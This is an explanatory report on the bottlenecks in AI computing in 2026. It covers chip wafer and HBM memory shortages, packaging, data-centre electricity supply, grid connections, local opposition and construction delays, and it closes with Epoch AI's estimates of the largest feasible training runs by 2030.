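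Customers that can't get enough wafers from TSMC have few alternatives. Samsung expects demand for its own processes at 8 nanometres and below to exceed capacity, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Samsung has begun moving equipment into a new factory in Taylor, Texas. Customers also can't switch suppliers quickly, because they have to adapt a chip's design to the new supplier's process.

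### Why memory became scarce

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory found in almost every computer and phone. Running an AI model takes a lot of it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte. The server also stores intermediate results for each token in a conversation, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. If these results take up 100 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes, and a hundred such conversations at once need another terabyte.

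Micron, the American memory maker, also attributes rising demand to larger models, longer texts and more work running at once (UDN's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺* (2026)). Chip designers are responding by putting more memory on each chip. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and its planned successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. Nvidia has also tripled the ordinary memory attached to each server processor in its newest systems. Demand for memory is therefore growing faster than the number of AI chips.

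HBM also takes up an unusual amount of factory capacity. Its makers stack several layers of DRAM and connect them with vertical wires, which take up space on each layer, and one faulty layer can spoil a stack. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4, the generation that makers introduced in 2026, needs nearly four times as much. At the three-to-one ratio, if a company moves 10 of its 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, those 10 wafers hold only as many bits as 3.3 ordinary wafers would, so its total output in bits falls by nearly 7%.

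HBM makes up an estimated 9% or so of global DRAM demand, measured in bits. If it takes three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, it would use more than a fifth of DRAM wafers. The difference in area per bit will probably grow. Samsung says the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will use larger pieces of silicon with many more layers of metal wiring (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"*).

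Supply is growing much more slowly than AI companies would like. Based on what manufacturers can supply, SK Hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25% in volume in 2027, according to *SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망"* (조, 2026). The company attributes the limited supply to the difficulty of advanced processes and the time it takes to build factories. Micron says each new process now brings a smaller increase in bits per wafer, so manufacturers need more floor space for the same growth.

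The three companies described their positions in September and October 2026. The table draws on *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026), *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (Khaleej Times, 2026), and the accounts of Micron's and SK Hynix's calls mentioned above.

| Company | Outlook for memory | Sold in advance |
|---|---|---|
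| SK Hynix | Shortage until 2030 | DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029 |
| Samsung | Tight supply through 2028 | All HBM for 2027 |
| Micron | Tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, with no end in sight | The great majority of HBM for 2027 |

These forecasts deserve some suspicion, because memory makers gain from predicting a long shortage: worried customers sign longer contracts at higher prices. SK Hynix counts orders still under discussion when it says it is sold out. Its signed long-term contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers' deposits are better evidence. Micron's customers have committed $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits, to secure supply under 26 long-term agreements.

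### Packaging and server assembly

In advanced packaging, the manufacturer mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring. That assembly sits on a larger board called a substrate, which connects it to the rest of the server. TSMC's version, CoWoS, was the main bottleneck earlier in the AI boom.

By March 2026, packaging was tight but easing, according to Chiam and colleagues. They argue that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of processor wafers can fill. Packaging is also easier to buy elsewhere, since Amkor and SPIL do similar work and Intel has a competing method that Google and Amazon have started to use. TSMC's finance chief said in October that demand for CoWoS packaging remained strong and that the company would ensure enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to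 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Larger packages could tighten supply again. 周 reports that TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, with more than 98% of them working, and plans packages 14 times that area, with up to 20 memory stacks, for 2028. The exposure area is about 860 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for at most 14 of the current packages or 5 of the planned ones, and fewer in practice because rectangles don't fill a circle. A packaging line handling the same number of wafers will therefore produce far fewer chips, though each will be more powerful.

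Nvidia is paying for more packaging capacity. Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026) describes agreements with Amkor worth nearly $3 billion, including advance payments, for capacity in Arizona and South Korea. An earlier plan called for 2.5 times as much substrate capacity within three years and twice as much chip testing between 2026 and 2027.

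Server assembly is a smaller constraint. Assemblers build AI chips into racks with ordinary processors, network switches and cooling. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's largest customers took about a month to bring its newest 72-chip racks into operation, half as long as the previous generation took. But assemblers can't finish a rack until they have every part, and the ordinary processors and switches in these racks also use TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers.

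### From wafers to finished chips

The number of chips that the industry can finish each month follows the same logic as the number that a power supply can run:

> finished chips = the smallest of (wafer starts × processors per wafer × yield), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging slots)

Wafer starts are the wafers that enter production, and yield is the share of processors that work.

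A hypothetical chip has a processor made of two pieces of silicon, each 800 square millimetres. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to 88 such pieces, but the curved edge wastes some of it, leaving around 64 whole pieces, enough for 32 processors.

Large pieces are hard to make without faults. If a wafer averages one random defect per 10 square centimetres, the chance that a piece of 8 square centimetres has none is e^(−0.8), or 45%. Manufacturers can still sell many damaged pieces by switching off the faulty part, so suppose the yield is 60%. With 20,000 wafer starts a month, that gives 20,000 × 32 × 0.6 = 384,000 processors a month.

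Suppose that each chip needs 8 memory stacks, memory makers deliver 2.4 million stacks a month, and packaging firms can handle 350,000 chips. The memory is enough for only 300,000 chips, so 84,000 good processors must wait for memory. The table changes one or two of these invented quantities at a time.

| Change | Processors made | Chips the memory allows | Chips packaging allows | Finished chips |
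|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 384,000 | 300,000 | 350,000 | 300,000 |
| 25% more wafers | 480,000 | 300,000 | 350,000 | 300,000 |
| 25% more memory | 384,000 | 375,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| 25% more memory and packaging | 384,000 | 375,000 | 437,500 | 375,000 |
| New design with 12 stacks per chip | 384,000 | 200,000 | 350,000 | 200,000 |

Increasing the memory supply by a quarter raises output by only a sixth, because packaging then becomes the limit. The new design reduces output by a third, even though no factory produces less.

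The tightest constraint has changed more than once. After the packaging shortage, Epoch AI considered high-bandwidth memory perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues ranked processor wafers first and memory second. Since then, Nvidia's commitments to buy components and capacity have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, which the company attributed mostly to long-term memory contracts. Rising memory prices also increase the value of such contracts, so this doesn't prove that memory is the tightest constraint again.

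Chiam and colleagues did a similar calculation for wafers that phone makers might give up. Phones were due to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of them to AI would allow about 0.7 million more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. That is only 6 or 7 Rubins per wafer, compared with 19 chips in the example above. The estimate looks low, although part of the difference may be because each Rubin also needs a share of other 3-nanometre chips. The extra processors could not be used without enough memory and packaging to match.

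### When new capacity arrives

Companies have announced many new factories, but few will open soon. The dates below for TSMC come from UDN's *整理包* (2026), those for Micron from Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) and UDN's earlier report, and those for Nvidia's suppliers from Trend.

| Company | New capacity | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | HBM packaging plant in Singapore | Early 2027 |
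| Micron | Memory factory in Tongluo, Taiwan | Mid-2027 |
| TSMC | Second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC | Additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC | Second factory in Japan, also 3-nanometre | 2028 |
| Kinsus | Over 3.5 times its current substrate capacity for Nvidia | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Micron | Additional cleanrooms | Late 2028 onwards |
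| SPIL | Advanced packaging for Nvidia | Mid-2029 |

These are mostly dates for first production, and Micron warns that a new factory usually needs several more quarters to build up its output. Samsung expects the memory industry to invest far more in 2027 but doubts that the increase will add much output even in 2028. TSMC's Arizona factory is slightly ahead of schedule, so the dates can move in either direction.

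### Where the chips can go

Export controls affect where AI chips run more than how many TSMC makes. The United States and several allies restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, HBM and EUV machines. Nvidia expects its total revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, even assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China, because customers elsewhere want more than it can supply.

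China's own production is small by comparison. Huawei makes its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain, and they were about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that by the end of 2025 China had received smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of its total computing capacity. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

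### Why the shortage may ease

AI companies can outbid other buyers for existing capacity long before new factories open. If AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output rises from just under 60% to 86%, AI companies will get nearly half again as many wafers without any new capacity. Part of this shift will happen without a bidding war, as phone makers move to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027.

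High memory prices are already hurting consumer electronics. SK Hynix expects shipments of phones and personal computers to fall in 2027. Samsung's phone and networks business lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 because of rising costs (Mathur, 2026, *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*). Its chip business, meanwhile, made record profits from the memory shortage.

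Weaker demand for consumer devices would free some memory production for AI chips, but a wafer yields only a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. Using those wafers for HBM instead would increase HBM supply by about a quarter. Chiam and colleagues expected a smaller fall of 10–15%, which they believe memory makers had already included in their plans.

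Memory makers also need a reason to switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM. In early 2026, ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that it was about as profitable to make as HBM. Contracts for 2027 should make HBM the more profitable of the two, as the investment bank Macquarie expects HBM prices to more than double that year, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂* (2026). Because customers negotiate HBM prices a year ahead, a shortage can take that long to affect what memory makers produce.

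Profits from the shortage are also paying for new factories. Micron kept 87% of its revenue after production costs in the quarter to early September, and it plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, compared with $27.4 billion in the whole of 2026. Samsung's investment in chips is up 62% in 2026, and TSMC is investing $60–64 billion that year. A new competitor, China's largest DRAM maker CXMT, might also help. News of its more compact memory design caused a sharp fall in memory companies' share prices in October, as UDN reported in *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年* (2026). But producing large volumes of HBM from a new design is still a long way off.

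Demand could weaken as well. Even after a jump in late October, SK Hynix's shares were almost 50% below their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that delays in building data centres would slow AI spending (Inc. Russia (2026)). Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said chipmakers would quickly be affected if the largest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or slower development at AI laboratories (The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026)).

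### Why it may persist

Taking wafers from other products gives AI only a one-time increase in supply. When AI already uses 86% of 3-nanometre output, taking the rest would increase its supply by just 16%. After that, growth has to come from new factories, more efficient designs or newer processes such as 2-nanometre, which phone makers also want.

A shortage at one factory can also delay another. A memory maker that finishes a cleanroom early still needs machines from ASML, which expects to fall short of demand through 2028. Each step has so few suppliers that customers can't easily switch if a project is late or a new process has poor yields.

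Manufacturers' caution may limit supply as much as construction time does. Memory companies have often built too many factories during booms and lost money when prices collapsed. A factory approved now may not reach full output until 2029, while AI spending could change within months. SK Hynix says it considers its customers' finances and supply chains, as well as their forecasts, before deciding how much to build.

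Long contracts move some of this risk to the buyers. SK Hynix has agreements of up to five years with 14 major customers, and Samsung wants such contracts to cover 60–70% of its capacity by 2030. These commitments give manufacturers more reason to build, but they don't make construction faster.

TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and their customers. It has also sent teams to the United States to check whether the data centres that will use its chips are being built on time and have electricity (UDN's *台積電法說會* (2026)). C.C. Wei, its chief executive, said in October that the reports were good and that TSMC would expand as fast as it could.

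## Supplying the electricity

TSMC has good reason to check on its customers' power supply, because chips can't be used until a site has the electricity to run them. Building a large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months. Its electricity may depend on a new power plant, a gas pipeline, transmission lines, transformers, a grid connection and the consent of local residents, any of which can take longer than constructing the data centre.

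### From one chip to a whole site

A current AI chip draws about a kilowatt, roughly as much as a microwave oven. By Epoch AI's figures for overhead, Nvidia's 1.2-kilowatt GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts including its share of the server and network, and 2.9 including cooling and electrical losses at peak load. OpenAI planned a similar amount for its site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.2 gigawatts for 400,000 chips of this generation, or 3 kilowatts per chip, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, prepared with Epoch AI.

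A site's average draw over a year is much lower than its peak, because servers are not always busy. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, calculate a server's average power as

> average power = (power when working × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

A server that draws 10 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle would average 8.4 kilowatts at the 80% utilisation the study assumes for training, and 3.6 kilowatts at the 20% it assumes for inference in 2030. Inference servers are often idle because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours. Cooling and electrical losses are also lower on average than at peak. Over a whole year, they add only about 14% at AI facilities, compared with the 40% that Epoch AI allows for peak load.

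Grid connections have to cover a data centre's peak demand. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of their connections' capacity on average, though they note that good records are scarce.

### Gigawatts at one place, terawatt-hours over a year

xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the world's largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Running at full load all year, it would use 8.3 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, so Colossus 2 would account for less than 2% of the 2025 total.

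A gigawatt is a very large load for a local grid, though. EPRI reports that xAI's earlier Memphis site drew 150 megawatts in 2025, or 5% of the local utility's peak demand. A one-gigawatt site would equal a third of that peak. A country can therefore have plenty of electricity over the year and still have nowhere to connect a large site by a given date.

Demand is already concentrated in a few places. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that data centres will need 16.6 gigawatts from utilities in Virginia in 2026 and 13.5 in Texas, where demand is growing by 36% a year.

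Data centres' yearly energy use is also rising fast. The IEA's figures imply that it grew 17% in 2025, and The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* (2026) gives the same rate. In 2025 the agency projected that data centres worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres in the United States used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and project that they will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8%. The table shows how the projection changes with their assumptions.

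| Assumption | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 649 | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | 10.5% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | 10.7% |
| 15% more custom chips, such as Google's TPU | 664 | 12.1% |
| Inference servers busier, and drawing more when idle | 782 | 14.2% |
| All low assumptions together | 521 | 9.5% |
| All high assumptions together | 843 | 15.3% |

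The projection starts from forecasts of chip shipments and adds up the electricity the chips would use. It doesn't model limits on grid power, so it estimates demand rather than what utilities will be able to deliver. Some inputs are also weak. No one has published good measurements of how busy inference servers are, and the central case assumes that every custom AI chip in the world goes to the United States, because the shipment data don't record where the chips end up.

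Other forecasts differ a good deal. In early 2025, the IEA projected that American data centres would use only about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030. EPRI, which started from construction projects instead of chips, forecasts that they will use 9% to 17% of US electricity. Present use is also uncertain. The Deep Dive puts the American share at about 7%, but the growth rates in the Berkeley study imply between 5% and 6% for 2025.

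Using 649 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing 74 gigawatts on average. If data centres use half of their connections' capacity, they will need 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030, which means adding about 17 gigawatts each year. In the scenario with busier inference servers, energy use is 20% higher, but the connections stay the same size because the operators have installed the same equipment.

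Satellite images give a partial check on these numbers. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counts 65 gigawatts of data centres operating in the United States in November 2026 (*Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*, 2026). The Berkeley growth rates imply that data centres would use about 300 terawatt-hours for the year, an average of 34 gigawatts, or a little over half of that capacity.

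### Power plants and gas

American utilities can't build power plants as fast as developers ask for them. Rhodium Group, a research firm, modelled faster growth in data-centre demand and found that equipment shortages, connection queues and permits would prevent substantial new generation from opening by 2030 to meet it. Existing gas and coal plants would run for more of the year instead. That would supply more electricity over the year but add little when demand is highest, because most of those plants are already running then.

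Utilities have nevertheless promised large users 183 gigawatts, equal to 22% of the country's peak demand in 2025, according to an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026). More than half of that is with utilities that run only the wires and have no duty to ensure that the electricity is generated. In the area of PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, utilities have promised three times the capacity that Wood Mackenzie expects from planned power plants.

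The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and to fall 70 gigawatts short, according to Xinhua's *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (2026). Gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects at the data centres would reduce the gap to 33 gigawatts. Many announced sites are not real, and a forecast like this depends on how many are.

Most new generation for AI in the next few years will probably burn gas, but buyers wait several years for a gas turbine. Supplying a plant with fuel can also involve many separate delays, as it did at a New Mexico campus that STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle, which will supply computing power to OpenAI. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), reconstructs the delays there from public filings.

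The developers planned two gas plants for the campus. Each had to emit less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year to avoid a stricter permit, but state officials calculated that one could emit 521 tons and the other 388. For one plant, the application listed 34 turbines from two manufacturers "depending on availability for purchase". In March 2026, after receiving about 7,000 comments, the state postponed its decision to July and ordered a public hearing. A month later the developers dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons.

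The fuel cells still needed a new pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused to let it cross state land, and in May the federal energy regulator, FERC, opened a full review and asked for routes that avoid that land. The pipeline company said no such route was workable. Oracle had told investors in June to expect the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect its first power in 2029. Xinhua reports that in September Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a company's control, and that it will delay its payments if the campus isn't running on time in 2028.

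### Lines, transformers and grid connections

A data centre that relies on the public grid needs lines and substations with enough spare capacity. Without that capacity, it may be finished and have customers under contract before the power arrives. The Australian operator NextDC lost 44% of its market value in one day in October 2026 after it announced such a delay, according to The Straits Times' *Australian AI data centre operator NextDC shares shed 44% on revenue delay*. The local network company had suspended upgrades because of opposition from residents and others, which delayed the next increase in supply to one of NextDC's Melbourne sites until 2028. About A$140 million of contracted revenue will come later than planned.

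Transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site, are also in short supply. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, cites Bloomberg's finding that shortages of transformers and batteries are delaying American projects. Factories in the United States make too few of them, so developers still depend on Chinese parts despite high tariffs.

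A large site also needs the grid operator's approval to connect. The operator studies whether the new demand would overload lines or exceed the available generation, and it repeats some of this work when other projects join or leave the queue. Developers make the queue longer by applying in several places at once, planning to build wherever they get power first.

The most extreme example is Texas, where by April 2026 the grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of the requested power to be for projects that no one will build. A state law, Senate Bill 6, now makes applicants prove that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for a study and agree to cut their power use when the grid is short of power. Speculative applications slowed after that.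 In August 2026 Texas also paused connection approvals. Construction in the state continued, and in October Cleanview recorded the start of another 450-megawatt building at Abilene.

In June 2026 the federal regulator FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect large users, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Better rules could remove phantom projects and connect real ones sooner, but they wouldn't add any power lines.

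### Local consent

Residents object to data centres because of their water use, noise, pollution and, increasingly, their effect on electricity bills. Olivia Wang, an analyst at the data company Sightline Climate, told Latitude Media (2026) that community resistance had become "a true material driver of attrition". Developers in Michigan withdrew plans for a $1 billion site after months of protest, and the township then stopped considering new proposals for six months.

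By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums on new data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected these to have almost no effect on construction in 2026. The four Indiana counties they named as having moratoriums had no data centres, and in Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of capacity.

The politics have changed since that analysis in June. New York has paused state permits for large new sites. After the November elections, Cleanview counted nine states where the governor or governor-elect had promised or already imposed a pause. Those states have 41% of the country's planned capacity. The analytics firm Orennia estimates that the elections put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

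However, planned capacity is a poor measure of what the country would lose. At the end of 2025, Wood Mackenzie found that only a third of the planned total was in active development, and that newcomers to the industry were behind 39% of it. Most of the promised pauses apply to sites where construction hasn't begun, so if the governors keep their promises, the pauses should affect new construction first and computing capacity a year or two later.

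### How much of the 2026 capacity is late

The most widely quoted figure on delays comes from Sightline Climate (2026), which predicted in February that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. The figure is for the whole world, as Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported, but many news reports, including Sims's, applied it to the United States.

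Sightline Climate tracked 777 data centres of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024. About 140 of these, totalling 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and Sightline found no sign of work on the other 11. Construction takes 12 to 18 months, so a site that hadn't started by February was unlikely to open by December.

Taken literally, this would make nearly 70% of the capacity late. Sightline Climate's lower figure also takes account of the previous year, when 26% of expected capacity was late and another 10% of projects postponed their opening. Sightline originally wrote, in text republished by TMIA, that such delays "wouldn't be surprising", so the range is a judgement rather than the output of a model. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same numbers from a firm called Currence, but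 these repeat the February figures and so don't confirm them.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reject the prediction. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, and that Sightline Climate mostly counted big, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. Their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in the six months to June, and their forecast for sites that other companies lease out changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has an interest in discrediting Sightline's.

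Cleanview's later data support them on the amount of construction. Developers in the United States started building 38 gigawatts in the past 12 months, double the roughly 19 gigawatts implied for the 12 months before. Much of that should open in 2026, so 5 gigawatts worldwide was probably a serious undercount.

Delays have still been common. The cloud company Nebius said in November that some capacity it had expected from other firms in 2026 would arrive in the first half of 2027, and that it would reach a revenue target about two months late (CNA, *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump*, 2026). At Nebius's own New Jersey site, the builder had promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025, but satellite images suggest that only 25 had power by mid-December. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50-megawatt building took 10 or 11 months instead of the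 planned 4, a pace they still consider very fast.

Some delays had causes other than electricity. Late equipment and slow installation held up the New Jersey site, and Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also blames a shortage of skilled workers. Cancellations seem much rarer than delays. Sightline Climate had recorded only nine by February.

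### Ways round the grid

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can generate their own electricity. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports that Cleanview found a third of planned American data centres are meant to do so, mostly with gas. But Sightline Climate found that only 3% of the sites due in 2026 will rely on on-site power alone. Part of the difference is that many of the largest campuses will use both their own plants and the grid. Patrizio reports that sites with on-site or mixed power make up fewer than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity.

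Because turbines are scarce, developers are turning to equipment that utilities would normally avoid. Some install gas engines, and others use simpler turbines that are less efficient and pollute more, according to Smartmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu*. Several companies are converting engines from retired aircraft into generators, and xAI has installed eight of these in Mississippi for a large data centre. An analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy told Xinhua that a data centre using converted engines could be running in two years, and that speed now matters more to developers than cost or efficiency.

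A developer can also reduce how much power it needs from the grid at peak times. Grids are built to meet demand on a few very hot or cold days, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. Suppose a one-gigawatt site agrees to halve the power it draws from the grid for the 100 hours of the year when the grid is most stretched. It would give up 50 gigawatt-hours, or 0.6% of its maximum annual use, and the grid operator would have to supply it with only half a gigawatt during those hours. The site could slow down its chips or use batteries. A 2-gigawatt-hour battery could replace the missing half gigawatt for four hours before needing to recharge.

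This kind of flexibility suits training better than answering users, because a training run can pause and continue later. Anthropic has said it will reduce its power use during peak demand, and Martucci found that developers in September 2026 were accepting flexible arrangements they had once thought too unwieldy. Batteries and flexible use help with a shortage of gigawatts at certain hours, but they can't make up for a year-round shortage of generation in a region.

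Restarting a closed nuclear reactor avoids building a new one, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation, planned at the time to restart it in 2028. The power would arrive four years after the agreement and would be less than one large AI site needs at full capacity.

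Anthropic has most of its data centres in the United States but is expanding abroad, partly to depend less on American regulators and grids, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. NextDC's trouble in Melbourne suggests that foreign sites may face similar problems.

The longest-term option is to put the chips in orbit, where solar panels can work almost continuously and data centres need no grid connection. The developer would have to launch all the equipment, cool it without air or water, and manage without repairs. In November 2025 Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Even if they work, they will supply negligible computation, so orbital data centres can't relieve the shortages of the next few years.

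### Whether developers can buy their way out

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. A one-gigawatt site running at full load uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, which costs about $0.53 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. The 700,000 H100s needed to fill the site would cost $21 billion at their 2023 price of about $30,000 each. Smith and colleagues expect AI chips to last five years, so the chips would cost $4.2 billion a year, about eight times as much as the electricity.

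Newer sites give a similar answer. Cleanview estimates that the data centres developers have started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. Its construction figures imply that these sites total between 25 and 38 gigawatts, which makes the cost $26–40 billion per gigawatt. Over five years that is $5–8 billion a year, or 10 to 15 times the cost of the electricity. (The buildings will last longer than five years, so the true ratio is somewhat lower.)

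A developer could therefore pay three times the usual price for electricity and see its yearly costs rise by only about $1 billion. Delay may cost more. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that each quarter's delay to a one-gigawatt site loses about $10 billion in revenue. That figure may overstate the loss, because Nvidia profits when customers feel rushed and because revenue isn't profit. But even a fifth of it would be twice the extra cost of a year's electricity. This is why companies accept inefficient turbines and old aircraft engines.

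AI developers can outbid most other users for electricity, and some offer to compensate the people they outbid. Anthropic, which expects the American AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts over the next several years, has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that they cause. It is still working out how to do this for the sites it leases.

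Money doesn't shorten every wait, though. Oracle's partners in New Mexico could afford to replace their turbines with fuel cells, but they couldn't buy a route across land that the state refused to open. NextDC had customers under contract but couldn't make the network company resume its work. Paying more for a turbine may move a developer up the manufacturer's queue, but another buyer then waits longer. The total supply grows only when manufacturers expand their factories.

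Outbidding other users can also make the wait longer. If households see their bills rise, they have more reason to oppose the next site, and politicians have more reason to pause permits. In April 2026 a bipartisan group of governors urged PJM to protect ordinary customers from the costs of data centres, according to S&P Global. Pledges like Anthropic's may reduce this opposition if residents believe them and other developers make similar ones.

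Anthropic doesn't expect its money to remove the problem. In the share prospectus it published in October 2026, it warns that data centres in some regions depend on their own gas plants, and that developers may delay or abandon planned sites without secure fuel and pipelines. It adds that Texas can cut off large users in an emergency. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that the company expects regulatory hurdles if people think its search for power is raising their bills. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings show that Anthropic takes the danger seriously but not how likely it is.

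So far, the delays haven't stopped growth in the United States as a whole. Cleanview counts 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly as much as is already operating. Developers started work on a record 11.7 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026. Starts fell 28% to 8.4 gigawatts in the third quarter, but October was the second-busiest month on record. Three very large buildings accounted for more than a third of October's total, so the monthly figures will probably stay erratic.

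Construction starts show only that developers expect to get power. If construction takes the usual time, the sites started in the record second quarter will need electricity between spring and the end of 2027, when many of the new turbines, lines and pipelines may still be unfinished.

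## Which limit is reached first, and when

Developers are already waiting for both chips and electricity. Comparing the two shortages requires a common unit, the training compute that each would allow. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, is still the fullest attempt to do this. It estimates the largest training run that electricity, chips, data and communication delay would each allow by 2030 if it were the only limit.

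Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that figure keeps growing fourfold a year, it will increase about 4,000 times in six years and reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

| Limit | Main input for 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
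| Electricity across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | At least 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The lowest limit determines the total compute available for training. For electricity across several sites, the middle of Epoch AI's range on a logarithmic scale is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while its central estimate for chips is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI therefore expected electricity to be the first limit reached and chips the second, but the ranges overlap so much that this order was only a best guess.

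### The electricity estimate

The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1.7 kilowatts each, the chips needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

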